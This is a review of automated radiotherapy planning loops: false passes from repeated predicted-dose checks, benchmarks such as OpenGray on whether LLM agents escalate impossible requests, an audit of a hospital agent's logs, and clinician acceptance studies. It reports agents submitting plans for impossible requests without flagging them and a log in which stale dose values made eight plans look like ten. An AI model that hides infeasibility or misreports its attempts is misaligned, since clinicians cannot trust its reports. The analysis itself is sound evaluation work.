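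Planners also seem to put more effort into the organs they expect to be scrutinised. According to *Using feasibility dose–volume histograms to reduce intercampus plan quality variability*, planners at one cancer centre's main hospital and regional sites spared the parotids about equally well, but the regional plans left more room for improvement in organs near the midline, such as the larynx and oesophagus.

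A loop can also search for the lowest achievable organ dose without a model of past plans. Mihaylov, Mellon and colleagues (2018), in *Automated inverse optimization facilitates lower doses to normal tissue*, describe one for pancreatic cancer. It keeps lowering the organ objectives, with no organ limit to stop at, until the dose across the target becomes too uneven (a standard deviation of 5% of the prescription). In 12 patients, the average near-maximum dose to the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, fell from 24.7 Gy in the manual plans to 20.1 Gy, while the dose to the hottest 5% of the target rose by about 6%. The manual plans came from a different planning system, which may account for some of the difference.

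### Repeated predictions favour lucky errors

A loop that stops on predicted doses has a further weakness, which a small calculation makes clear. Suppose the limit for a parotid is a mean dose of 26 Gy, and the software allows a 2% tolerance band, so it accepts any prediction up to 26.52 Gy. The plan's true dose is 27 Gy. The predictions are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1.5 Gy. One prediction then passes with probability

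Φ((26.52 − 27) / 1.5) = Φ(−0.32) ≈ 0.37

But a planning loop adjusts the plan, predicts again, and stops at the first pass. If the adjustments leave the true dose at 27 Gy and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of five predictions passes is

1 − (1 − 0.37)⁵ ≈ 0.90

Without the band, the same plan would pass a single check with probability 0.25 and at least one of five with probability 0.77. Most of the risk of a false pass therefore comes from repeated checking, and the band adds to it. The final report would also be misleading, because a passing prediction averages about 25.5 Gy under these assumptions. A reviewer would typically see a plan 0.5 Gy inside the limit when it is really 1 Gy over.

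In practice, errors on the same patient are correlated. A model that underestimates the dose for one version of a plan will probably underestimate it for the next, because the anatomy hasn't changed. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the probability falls from 0.90 to about 0.72. If the errors are identical, all five checks pass or fail together, and the probability is back to 0.37.

There is some evidence that predictions get worse when a search relies on them. The quick estimate that Miao and colleagues used was off by an average of 0.22 Gy for weights the researchers had generated in advance and 0.36 Gy for weights the agent chose. The two tests involved different patients, and an average absolute error doesn't show whether the estimates for the agent's choices were too favourable. Still, the increase suggests that a clinic shouldn't assume a model will be as accurate in a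 search loop as it was in testing.

The 1.5 Gy error can be compared with results from *Learning the Dose Manifold* (Boyer-Chammard, Vauclin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a prediction model trained on head and neck plans from five centres and tested on 76 patients. For the mean parotid dose, the middle half of the model's errors ran from 2.03 Gy too low to 1.24 Gy too high. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 2.4 Gy. That probably overstates the error that matters here, because the model's predictions from anatomy were compared with the plans patients received, which also reflect the planners' trade-offs.

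The calculation also assumed no systematic error. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues retrained five published models on the same data, and each was significantly biased on at least three of seven measures. One typically predicted a maximum spinal cord dose 2.1 Gy too low. Such a bias affects every check in the same direction, so a loop could accept an excessive dose on its first attempt. A clinic also can't rely on the usual statistics for how well a model fits its training plans, because Janiszewska, Siudziński and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimization of Automated Radiotherapy Planning for Head and Neck Cancers* that these did not always predict clinical usefulness.

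One remedy is a guard band, which moves the stopping threshold below the limit to allow for the prediction's error. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. To be about 95% confident of meeting the 26 Gy limit, the loop should therefore stop only at a prediction of

26 − 1.645 × 1.5 ≈ 23.5 Gy

For the plan whose true dose is 27 Gy, the three thresholds compare as follows.

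| Highest prediction accepted | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing at least one of five independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 26.52 Gy (limit plus 2%) | 37% | 90% |
| 26.00 Gy (the limit) | 25% | 77% |
| 23.53 Gy (guard band) | 1% | 5% |

The 95% means that a plan exactly at the limit would pass a single check 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that a passing plan meets the limit, which also depends on how many borderline plans the loop produces. The 95% figure assumes that the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, that 1.5 Gy is the right standard deviation for this patient, and that the loop checks only once. With five independent checks, the plan at the limit would pass at least one of them 23% of the time, and the threshold would have to drop to about 22.5 Gy to restore the 5% rate. With a standard deviation of 2.4 Gy, even a single check would need a threshold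 of about 22 Gy.

The loop must now spare the parotid by 2.5 Gy more than the clinic asks. For a gland well away from the tumour, this may barely affect the rest of the plan. Where the gland overlaps the target, the extra sparing has to reduce target coverage or increase the dose to another organ, or the loop keeps going until it runs out of rounds.

A full dose calculation before submission is usually the better solution. The loop can still use predictions to search, but the plan must then pass on its calculated dose, so it can't be accepted because of a favourable prediction error. In Miao and colleagues' study, a single full optimisation and calculation took about five minutes. Most of the clinical systems described so far already calculate the dose before they stop, so this problem mainly affects faster designs that skip the step. A full calculation doesn't correct a limit that is too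 loose or supply a missing goal.

### What the goals leave out

Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023) explain in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* that dose-volume metrics have been the main numerical test of a plan for decades. But a dose-volume histogram doesn't show where in an organ the dose falls, so two plans can have identical curves for the rectum and put the highest dose in different parts of it.

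Where a plan puts its permitted 1% or 3% of the volume can matter to the patient. *Planning With Patient-Specific Rectal Sub-Region Constraints Decreases Probability of Toxicity* (Lafond, Barateau and colleagues, 2020) built on earlier work that had identified a region in the lower front part of the rectum where the dose strongly predicts later bleeding. A plan that concentrates the permitted volume there may be riskier than one that spreads the same volume elsewhere. Both would get the same score, so a loop that uses only the metrics can't distinguish them, though a physician who scrolls through the dose on the scan can.

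Loosely worded goals let other faults through. *Planning quality and delivery efficiency of sMLC delivered IMRT treatment* describes throat cancer plans made to the rules of the RTOG H-0022 trial. The trial allowed no more than 1% or 1 cubic centimetre of the tissue outside the targets to receive over 72.6 Gy (110% of the prescribed dose). In one plan, 43 cubic centimetres received more than that, but the plan still met every criterion because this was only about 0.5% of the tissue outside the targets. The paper notes that the plan might be clinically unacceptable.

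Adding goals helps only with problems someone has anticipated. In the glioblastoma trial, Wang and colleagues also replanned patients treated with protons, and the new plans met more of the protocol's criteria. But in the case they illustrate, the new plan raised the maximum dose in the target and irradiated more of the brain.

A plan can meet every goal and still be based on wrong inputs. For example, neither a stricter threshold nor a full dose calculation would have exposed the 3 mm margin in the plans of Court and colleagues.

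### Bands above, below and around a target

A tolerance band can be one-sided or two-sided. For an organ with a limit L and a tolerance t, a one-sided band accepts any dose D that satisfies

D ≤ L × (1 + t)

There is no lower bound, since less dose to a healthy organ is better. A two-sided band around a desired dose D* accepts

|D − D*| ≤ t × D*

A two-sided tolerance band suits the target, where too little dose risks leaving cancer alive and too much can injure tissue inside or beside it. The prostate directive, for example, requires the median target dose to be within 1% of 60 Gy. Such a band is a poor fit for an organ that should be spared, as in Wang and Xing's autopilot, because it penalises lowering the organ's dose below the goal.

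The one-sided formula effectively raises the limit. A guard band is also one-sided but lies below the limit, so at most one of them can be right for a given goal. A developer who writes a 2% tolerance into the code makes a small clinical decision that the reviewer may not know about.

Reviewers in clinical trials grade plans as per protocol, acceptable variation or unacceptable deviation. The middle grade is a tolerance band, and the score shows when a plan falls within it. That information is lost if planning software reports a parotid dose of 26.4 Gy simply as "met". *A comparison of two methodologies for radiotherapy treatment plan optimization and QA* points out that a deviation may reflect unfavourable anatomy as well as poor planning, so the grades still need interpretation.

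A pass is even harder to interpret if many plans stop at the threshold. Suppose a loop lowers the parotid dose in small steps and stops at the first value below 26 Gy. One patient's anatomy would allow 15 Gy and another's no less than 25.5 Gy, but both plans finish at about 25.9 Gy. The second plan is nearly as good as it can be, while the first gives the gland about 11 Gy more than necessary.

A pass is evidence of quality only if good plans are more likely to pass than mediocre ones. If a loop keeps going until its plan passes, good and mediocre plans alike will have passed by the time they are submitted, so a pass doesn't help distinguish them. It still rules out a plan that is far over the limit. But a finer dose calculation can put a plan at the threshold over the limit, as happened twice in Christchurch.

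How closely plans bunch near the limit depends on the system. The Ethos plans that Visak and colleagues made from standard limits averaged 20.0 Gy in the far parotid, well below the 26 Gy limit, because an optimiser can keep lowering an organ's dose after reaching the limit. Bunching is most likely when a loop tightens its objectives gradually and checks after every step.

### The case for stopping early

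A loop still need not run for as long as it can, because returns diminish quickly. When Miao and colleagues limited their best agent to three full calculations, it had made 54% of its eventual improvement after the first and 88% after the second. Raising the limit to 16 increased the average improvement from 0.61 to 0.69 Gy, but it also increased the time per case from 27 to 136 minutes.

Delay can harm patients. Jafar and Jia (2026), in *Towards human-centric intelligent treatment planning for radiation therapy*, cite research in which each day of delay raised the risk of death from high-grade glioma, a group of fast-growing brain tumours, by 2%. They report that in head and neck cancer, delay can reduce control of the tumour in and around its original site by up to 12–14% per week. Planning can take days, they add, when a case goes back and forth between planner and reviewers.

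Those figures are a stronger reason to avoid slow exchanges between people than to avoid a few more rounds of computing, which can run overnight. The exception is online adaptive radiotherapy, in which the team revises the plan while the patient lies on the treatment table. An extra half-hour is impractical in that setting, and the bladder and bowel can move while the software runs.

Pushing organ doses down can also make a plan more complicated to deliver. The knowledge-based plans of Visak and colleagues, which lowered the parotid dose by a further 5 Gy, needed about 9% more monitor units, a measure of the machine's radiation output. They also used more small beam openings, which require the machine to position its parts very precisely. Still, all the plans passed their delivery checks, and optimisation took no longer than with standard limits.

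A loop may also be optimising towards a dose that no plan can achieve. Tol and colleagues predicted doses that were too low for organs overlapping the target, and Boyer-Chammard and colleagues warn that an unachievable dose goal can make the optimisation fail. A loop that keeps optimising towards such a goal may use up all its rounds, or reduce target coverage that the physician would rather have kept.

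Early stopping is therefore easiest to defend when the last few rounds barely improved the plan. A record of the gains from each round would let a reviewer judge whether that was the case. A loop that stops at the first plan that meets the limits may leave no such record, because it runs no further rounds to improve that plan.

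## Do planning agents know when to stop and ask for help?

A planning loop can finish without a good plan because the software chose the wrong objectives or because the clinic asked for something that the patient's anatomy rules out. More rounds may correct the objectives, but they can't make an impossible request achievable. In that case the agent should escalate, which means stopping the loop and referring the case to a person. Researchers can't tell from the final dose which problem occurred, so to test whether an agent escalates when it should, they need cases in which they already know whether an acceptable plan exists.

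Tests of whether AI agents know when to stop and ask for help are new in medicine. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) describes one for healthcare agents in general. OpenGray, which Nusrat and Thind published in October 2026, tests this in radiotherapy planning.

### Six tasks with known answers

Nusrat and Thind built OpenGray from a public set of 100 head and neck cases. Each case includes the matrix that converts beam intensities into dose, so anyone can recalculate a plan's dose exactly. They used 10 patients to develop the planning systems, 30 to evaluate them, and the other 60 only to calibrate a plan-quality score. They created up to six tasks for each evaluation patient.

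| Task | What the request contains | Correct decision | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine planning | The usual goals | Submit a plan | 30 |
| Conflicting note | A physician's note that contradicts a formal goal | Flag the note, then submit or escalate | 30 |
| Missing structure | A hard goal for the left optic nerve, which nobody has outlined | Escalate | 30 |
| Coverage/cap contradiction | A target D99 of at least 78 or 78.5 Gy, and a maximum of 77 Gy anywhere in the body | Escalate | 29 |
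| Overlap contradiction | A high dose to a target that shares tissue with the mandible, which has a low limit | Escalate | 10 |
| Feasible control | A very strict but achievable limit for the spinal cord | Submit a plan | 25 |

The feasible control shows whether a system can tell a difficult request from an impossible one. Before setting the spinal cord limit, Nusrat and Thind found a plan that met it and every other hard goal, using the same optimiser and computing budget that the systems would have. They stored that plan as proof that the task was feasible. In most of these tasks, they lowered the limit from the usual 45 Gy to between 33.6 and 39.4 Gy.

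Four systems attempted each task, with up to three optimisations per attempt. The simplest was a script that set objectives from the goals and adjusted their priorities after every optimisation. The second ran hand-written arithmetic checks for missing structures and both contradictions, and passed the case to the script if it found nothing wrong. In the third, which Nusrat and Thind call the interpreter, a language model read the request once and either escalated it or handed it to the script. The fourth was a full agent, in which the language model carried out every planning step.

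Both language-model systems had the same instructions. They were to escalate any goal for a missing structure, and to escalate incompatible goals after showing that they conflicted. Otherwise they were to make a plan and report any goals it missed. Each system attempted every task twice with GPT-5.6 Terra, a large commercial model from OpenAI, and twice with Ministral 3 8B, a small open model that runs on a desktop computer.

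### Proving that no plan can exist

The request itself shows that the coverage goal contradicts the dose cap, since no part of the target can reach 78 Gy if nothing in the body may exceed 77 Gy. The overlap contradiction depends on the anatomy.

Suppose a target contains 1,000 voxels and shares 20 of them with the mandible. The target's D99 must be at least 66.5 Gy, so about 10 of its voxels may receive less. Even if all of those are in the overlap, the other 10 shared voxels must receive at least 66.5 Gy. The mandible's limit allows only 3 of its voxels to exceed 60 Gy, so no arrangement of beams can satisfy both goals.

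In general, let O be the number of shared voxels. Let m be the number of target voxels that may fall below the target's minimum dose, and n the number of organ voxels that may exceed the organ's limit, with the minimum higher than the limit. The target goal then puts at least O − m shared voxels above the organ's limit, while the organ goal allows at most n. Both can hold only if O − m ≤ n, so no plan can meet both goals when

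O > m + n

In one of the real cases, a target and the mandible shared 631 voxels. The goals allowed 286 underdosed target voxels and 3 overdosed mandible voxels, so the overlap exceeded the combined allowance by 342 voxels.

The test can prove that a request is impossible but not that it is possible. With 12 shared voxels in the small example, 10 could be underdosed and 2 overdosed, so the count doesn't prove the request impossible. The goals might still be unachievable, because dose can't change abruptly from one voxel to the next.

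The case summary gave the systems the number of voxels in each structure and the fraction that overlapped each target, so finding the contradiction took only a few lines of arithmetic.

### What the systems decided

This table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in the correct decision when Terra was the language model. The overall figure, which Nusrat and Thind call decision accuracy, leaves out routine planning and the conflicting notes.

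| System | Missing structure | Coverage/cap | Overlap | Feasible control | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| Arithmetic checks and script | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Interpreter and script | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 95.4 |
| Full agent | 100 | 96.6 | 25 | 100 | 92.1 |

The language model handled problems stated in the request well. The interpreter responded correctly to the conflicting note in all 60 attempts and the full agent in 59, while both scripted systems ignored the notes. The script's perfect score on missing structures overstates its ability to recognize them, because it escalated only after the software rejected its attempt to set an objective for the absent nerve, and it gave the reason as "other".

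The interpreter escalated 10 of 20 attempts at the overlap contradictions, and the full agent escalated only 5. With only 10 patients, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (25% to 75% for the interpreter and 10% to 40% for the full agent), but even the upper limits are poor for a problem with a definite answer. The decisions were also inconsistent. The full agent never escalated both attempts at the same task. In the case with the largest conflict, 550 voxels over the allowance, each system escalated one attempt and submitted a plan on the other. The arithmetic checks missed only the case with the smallest conflict, 2 voxels over, because they used rounded figures and left a small safety margin.

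The instructions probably contributed to these failures. They allowed the model to escalate incompatible goals only after it had demonstrated the conflict, so a model that didn't do the arithmetic had no grounds to escalate. Whenever the interpreter passed an overlap task to the script, the reason given was that no incompatibility had been demonstrated. In all 15 of its misses, the full agent used its three optimisations and then submitted a plan with a list of unmet goals, without describing the request as impossible.

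During development, an interpreter that used Terra and the full case summary had escalated all 25 overlap attempts across five other patients. A clinic that had tried the system on those patients would have had no warning of the later failures.

Ministral did worse throughout. Its interpreter escalated 6 of the 20 overlap attempts and its full agent escalated 4, and none of the interpreter's six explanations mentioned the mandible. In the feasible control, where a good plan was available, the interpreter escalated 8 of the 50 attempts and the full agent escalated 7. Many of Ministral's other failures were technical, since the interpreter's reply didn't follow the required format in 113 of 188 attempts.

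With Terra, every system submitted a plan for every feasible control, and submitting counted as correct. But 24% of those plans missed a hard goal that the stored plan had met. The most common failure was too little dose in the 70 Gy target, by 0.2 to 9.7 Gy beyond the permitted tolerance. The stored plans had met the same goals with about 3 Gy to spare.

When Nusrat and Thind reran the script with up to ten times as many iterations per optimisation, the same six plans failed on the same goals, and the dose in the 70 Gy target changed by no more than about 0.02 Gy. The script had chosen poor objectives, and the extra iterations only optimised the plans more precisely for those objectives.

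All the deficient plans came with an accurate list of unmet goals. This is much better than a false pass, and arguably serves partly as an escalation. However, the full agent produced the same kind of report for impossible requests as for achievable ones that it had planned badly, so the physician can't tell from the report whether to relax a goal or have somebody make a better plan.

### How a high score hid the failures

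Nusrat and Thind averaged the task scores within each patient, then across patients. Only 10 of the 30 patients had an overlap task, so these tasks made up about 9% of the overall score. A system that missed every overlap contradiction and got everything else right would have scored 90.8%. The missing-structure and feasible-control tasks, which every system handled correctly with Terra, made up 60% of the score.

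The low weight might be reasonable if such conflicts were rare in clinics, but the benchmark includes no estimate of how common they are. Weighting the four scored tasks equally lowers the interpreter's accuracy from 95.4% to 87.5% and the full agent's from 92.1% to 80.4%. The scoring also ignored the quality of submitted plans. If a feasible control had counted as correct only when the plan met every hard goal, each system's original score would have been 6.4 points lower.

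*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one but not the other. An agent earns credit only if it gets both right, so one that always acts scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. OpenGray has no such pairs. Its feasible controls change the spinal cord limit, and none repeats an overlap task with slightly fewer shared voxels. It therefore can't show whether a system that escalates an impossible overlap would also escalate one that is difficult but feasible.

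Language-model agents generally struggle to recognise impossible tasks. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models planning puzzles, some of which had no solution. The models recognised the unsolvable puzzles in under 10% of attempts, though they almost never gave up on a solvable one. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed a tool that each task required. The best of nine models still carried on in 23.5% of cases, and the worst in 73.9%. Newer models may do better, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's ability to recognise when not to act was largely independent of its skill at the tasks.

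OpenGray's results come from one dataset, two types of contradiction and two language models. The plans also didn't account for the limits of a real treatment machine. None of the 540 submitted plans met the complexity limit that the dataset's reference plans meet, and enforcing that limit might make some of the feasible controls infeasible. The impossibility proofs would still hold, because extra restrictions can't make an impossible plan possible. Nusrat and Thind wrote the arithmetic checks for the specific contradictions in the test, so the checks would miss a conflict that nobody had anticipated.

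### Ten attempts and no way to stop

Nusrat and Thind looked for the same failures in the logs of SAGE, their hospital's radiosurgery agent, which they had helped develop. They examined all 39 available runs from July to September 2026, covering 31 patients prescribed 21 Gy in one session. The plan met all five goals in 35 runs, usually after one dose calculation and never after more than four. In each of the other four runs, one goal failed in every plan until the software reached its limit of ten attempts.

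| Run | Goal that kept failing | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 27, first run | Normal brain receiving 12 Gy or more | under 10 cm³ | 11.56–12.27 cm³ |
| Patient 27, second run | Share of the target receiving 21 Gy | over 95% | 74.70–82.35% |
| Patient 30, first run | Maximum dose in the target | under 26.5 Gy | 27.49–28.24 Gy |
| Patient 30, second run | Maximum dose in the target | under 26.5 Gy | 26.90–28.11 Gy |

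Patient 27's two runs failed on goals that tend to conflict, since a higher dose to the target usually means a higher dose to the surrounding brain. The failures are consistent with goals that can't all be met, but nobody has a proof of this or a stored plan for these patients. We can't tell from the logs whether the goals were impossible or SAGE planned badly.

Across the 39 runs, SAGE's language model wrote 88 replies, and each one listed exactly the goals that were failing according to the values it had received. But its instructions gave it no option to stop or request review, so it could only propose another set of priorities.

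For the second run on Patient 30, the instructions did tell the model to write a warning, "not feasible with priorities", if the maximum dose still failed after four attempts. The dose failed ten times, but the model never wrote the warning. The prompt didn't include the attempt number and showed at most the three latest attempts, so the model couldn't determine that four had failed. In its written reasoning for attempt 7, the model counted the three attempts it could see and postponed the warning.

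The logs contained another failure in attempt 9 of Patient 27's first run, when the model shortened its list of seven objectives with an ellipsis. Only the first objective reached Eclipse, which could not optimise a plan without a minimum dose for the target. Attempts 9 and 10 therefore produced no new dose, and the software reported the values from attempt 8 again. Someone who saw only the goal values would think that SAGE had tried ten plans when it had tried eight.

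The option to escalate is useful only if an agent has a rule for when to escalate and the information needed to apply it. SAGE had no such option, and its closest equivalent to an escalation rule relied on a number the model never received. OpenGray's full agent could escalate at any time, but its rule required a proof that the agent usually failed to work out. The audit covers one agent at one hospital, and four failed runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but it is good evidence that an agent can identify a persistent failure and still have no effective way to report it.

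### Choosing when to stop in RadOncGym

RadOncGym, the research environment of Miao and colleagues, lets the agent decide when to use its three full optimisations and when to stop. The quick estimate gives only one figure for expected improvement, with its uncertainty, while a full optimisation shows how far the plan misses each clinical limit. A second call to the language model reviews each request for a full optimisation and can return it for revision first. The agent may stop once the software has evaluated at least one proposal.

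The agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol made 1,765 of the 1,800 full optimisation requests available to it across 600 planning problems, although its instructions told it not to request one merely because some remained. It typically used its three requests per problem on turns 2, 4 and 7 and stopped on turn 9. The final plan has to come from a full optimisation, so by then the agent usually had nothing left to decide. The study is therefore a weak test of whether the agent can judge that a plan is good enough.

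Stopping behaviour also depended on the model. The agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol almost always ended the search itself, but under the same rules Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 83.2% of problems and Qwen3.6-27B in 64.7%. The remaining searches ran to the 16-turn limit.

Miao and colleagues compared letting the agent choose when to calculate and stop with a fixed schedule of 13 quick estimates followed by three full optimisations, with no early stopping. On the fixed schedule, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent reduced the average violation of the clinical limits by 0.59 Gy from the starting plan and took 21 minutes per problem. The agent that chose its own timing reduced it by 0.61 Gy and took 27 minutes. Most of the benefit evidently came from the weights the agent proposed, and very little from its choice of when to calculate or stop.

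The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the agent on the fixed schedule also received less feedback, with no breakdown by organ, and was wrongly told that it controlled the full optimisations. If either disadvantage affected its results, freedom over timing was worth even less than the 0.02 Gy difference suggests. A conventional search algorithm gained more from flexible timing, reducing its target violations by 0.24 Gy instead of 0.16 Gy. But its advantage in a separate comparison with expert plans shrank from 0.25 to 0.07 Gy. These results come from 60 patients, one random seed and a simplified planning model, so they provide little evidence about clinical benefit.

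The term "escalation" in RadOncGym's prompts and logs can mislead readers, because Miao and colleagues use it for a request for a full optimisation rather than for human help. The agent has no action for consulting a person, so it uses the same stop command whether or not its best plan meets the clinical limits.

In one recorded case, the agent stopped while its plan still missed its dose goals. The first full optimisation left the D99 of the 70 Gy target about 6 Gy too low and both parotids over their limits. The second reduced the dose to the right parotid by 2.8 Gy but barely changed the target dose. After several more estimates, the agent used its last full optimisation, which lowered the average violation only from 2.22 to 2.19 Gy. It stopped on the next turn and had no way to ask a physician whether the target or the parotids mattered more.

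## How often do clinicians accept automated plans, and what does acceptance show?

After a planning loop stops, a clinician can approve the plan, change it or send it back. In published studies, clinicians find most automated plans acceptable, and the acceptance rate is often similar to or higher than the rate for manual plans. These rates are easy to overinterpret because researchers define "acceptable" in different ways and reviewers often disagree about the same plan.

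### Ratings in recent studies

In a 2026 study, Boyer-Chammard and colleagues combined their dose prediction model with an optimiser to make complete head and neck plans. They then showed reviewers one plan for each of 30 past patients. Fifteen plans were automated, and 15 were the ones clinics had used. Three senior radiation oncologists and a senior medical physicist, working in three countries, each rated 20 plans without knowing which were automated.

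For 14 of the 15 automated plans, but only one clinical plan, every reviewer who saw the plan would have used it unchanged. Four of the clinical plans each had at least one reviewer who wanted the plan redone, and none of the automated plans did, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The poor result for the clinical plans is odd, since physicians had approved them all and used them to treat patients. Much of it reflects disagreement among the reviewers, who agreed on only two of the 14 clinical plans that at least two people rated, compared with 13 of 14 automated plans. Unanimous acceptance is hard to reach when reviewers disagree this often. If each reviewer had accepted a random half of the clinical plans, only about one plan in six would have been accepted by everyone who rated it. The plans also came from five centres with different protocols, so some reviewers may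 have marked plans down for following another hospital's practices.

The automated plans seem to have spared the organs better. When the researchers made automated plans for all 30 patients, the median dose reduction was 2.4 Gy in the left parotid and 4.1 Gy in the right, while the D95 of the main target fell by about 0.6 Gy. But every automated plan used the same two arcs at the same angles, so reviewers may have recognised some of them. Several of the researchers work for Therapanacea, which has an interest in the result.

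Another study reports similarly high acceptance, but with a much looser definition. *One-for-All Adaptive Radiotherapy Planning Agent* (Pan, Luca and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revises a plan in under two minutes from a scan taken just before treatment. Medical physicists sorted its plans into five ranks. Rank 1 plans broke a dose limit that the patient's original plan had met. Rank 2 plans kept to those limits and counted as acceptable, even though they were worse than the plans the clinic had made by hand.

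For X-ray treatment, 93% to 99% of the agent's plans were acceptable in this sense, depending on the part of the body, but only 48% to 72% were about as good as the manual plan or better. So for some cancers, roughly half of the agent's plans were worse than those the clinic's own staff had produced.

Nemoto, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, asked two radiation oncologists to compare automated and manual plans for 16 patients without telling them which was which. The oncologists judged a plan acceptable if it met every dose limit in two Japanese trial protocols, and all 16 automated plans did. One automated plan missed an American trial group's criterion for how steeply the dose should fall outside the target, but that criterion wasn't part of the acceptability test.

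The two oncologists then chose which plan they would rather use. One preferred the automated plan in ten of the 16 cases and had no preference in one, while the other preferred it in six. They gave the same answer in 11 cases. Two of the study's seven authors owned stock in the company that makes the prediction software, and three had received grants from it. In *Automated radiotherapy planning for volumetric modulated arc therapy in lung cancer*, four physicians each rated plans for 15 cases. They preferred the automated plan in 34 of the 60 ratings and the manual plan in 13, and saw no difference in the other 13.

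Clinicians were accepting automated plans at high rates a decade ago, when the software was much simpler. Cardenas and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hansen and colleagues, who made a manual and an automated plan for each of 30 consecutive head and neck patients. In a blinded comparison, clinicians chose the automated plan for treatment in 29 cases. Cardenas and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Olanrewaju and colleagues, in which physicians from several institutions reviewed plans for 50 head and neck patients. The physicians judged 88% of the automated plans usable without changes, compared with 78% of the plans that clinics had delivered.

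### What "clinically acceptable" means

Reviewers accepted 78% of the human plans without changes, though other doctors had already approved and delivered all of them. An acceptance rate for automated plans therefore means little unless human plans have gone through the same review.

Baroudi and colleagues describe clinical acceptability as ill-defined, with no standard measure. Researchers commonly ask three or more oncologists to rate each plan on a scale of three to five points, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", with minor and major revisions in between. The scales differ between studies, as does the line between minor and major revisions. Oncologists often decide from a plan's general look, such as where the hottest spots fall, rather than from its dose metrics. Their decision can also depend on how the dose is displayed. Lines of equal dose show small hot and cold spots well, but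 can mislead if the lines or colours are poorly chosen. A continuous colour wash may not show those spots clearly.

Under any of these definitions, "acceptable" is a minimum standard, so a reviewer can find two plans acceptable and still strongly prefer one. News reports sometimes miss this distinction. Gormely (2021), in *Machine learning model creates treatment plans for patients with prostate cancer*, wrote that clinicians had deemed a model's plans as good as human ones or better about nine times out of ten. In the underlying study, oncologists found 89% of the model's plans acceptable and chose the model's plan over the human one in 72% of cases.

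A high acceptance rate also can't show whether reviewers are careful. If a system makes good plans, careful and careless reviewers will both approve nearly all of them. To tell the two apart, researchers have to include plans with known faults.

### How far reviewers disagree

Radiation oncologists disagree about which plan is better and about what is wrong with a plan. Baroudi and colleagues describe a study by Gronberg and colleagues in which three physicians each chose between two plans for each of 20 head and neck cases. All three chose the same plan in only half of the cases. If they had chosen at random, they would have all agreed in about a quarter of the cases, so the physicians shared some standards, but not many.

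In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, four radiation oncologists considered 90–95% of the AI plans acceptable. Two almost never preferred the AI plan to the manual one, and the other two often did. In 35% of cases, all four rated the AI plan as equal to or better than the manual plan. The paper attributes the results in the other cases to personal preference and recommends more training and shared guidelines.

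A single physician's choices can also vary from one occasion to the next. In a study of cancers of the nasopharynx, behind the nose, which Baroudi and colleagues also cite, this variation was greater than the variation between physicians.

Physicians disagree even more about what they would improve. Gronberg and colleagues (2023) asked three physicians to flag organs whose dose should be lower, and Cardenas and colleagues report that 83% of the flagged organs were flagged by only one of the three. The other 17% had two or three flags each, so a flagged organ had on average between 1.17 and 1.34 flags out of a possible three. If a clinic had relied on one of these physicians, chosen at random, that reviewer would have flagged on average only about 39% to 45% of the organs that the group flagged.

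Carlos Cardenas takes this as a reason to let software do the flagging, since it would apply the same standard to every plan. Software would be more consistent, but the count doesn't show whether an organ with a single flag is a matter of taste or a real problem that two physicians overlooked. Either way, a plan that one reviewer returned without comment could easily have drawn a request from another. Similarly, a stopping rule that developers have tuned until one physician is satisfied could easily fail to satisfy another.

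### When the patient is real

Many of the reviewers described so far were judging plans that would not be used for treatment. In 2021, researchers at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto tested whether that matters. *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021) reports that the hospital was believed to be the first to use AI in this way on real patients.

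The study, which Chris McIntosh and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*, used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. According to UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), the hospital network's own account, the researchers trained the system on high-quality plans for 99 past prostate cancer patients. For a new patient, it compared thousands of features of the scan and the contours to find the most similar past patients, then inferred a complete treatment from theirs. A radiation therapist also made a plan for the same patient in the usual way.

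The treating oncologist then saw both plans without knowing which was which, rated each against standard criteria and chose one. In the first phase, the 50 patients had already had their treatment, so the choice had no consequences. In the second phase, another 50 patients were about to begin, and the clinic used whichever plan the oncologist chose. Ridley, in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, gives the results:

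| | Patients already treated | Patients about to start | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine plan rated acceptable | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Machine plan chosen over the human plan | 83% | 61% | 72% |

Oncologists found the machine plans acceptable nearly as often as before, but they chose them much less often. With 50 patients in each phase, a rough 95% confidence interval for that drop is 5 to 39 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. The interval for the 61% is about 47% to 75%, so oncologists treating real patients may have had no overall preference for the machine plans.

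McIntosh and colleagues, quoted by Ridley, thought the main cause was a "change in the perception and preference of the treating physician". Tom Purdie, the senior author, says in UHN's account that physicians may judge differently when they feel a patient's care is at stake. A decline in the quality of the machine plans seems a less likely cause. The review *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer* reports that oncologists became less likely to choose machine plans that were better by quantitative measures and had been through a consensus review.

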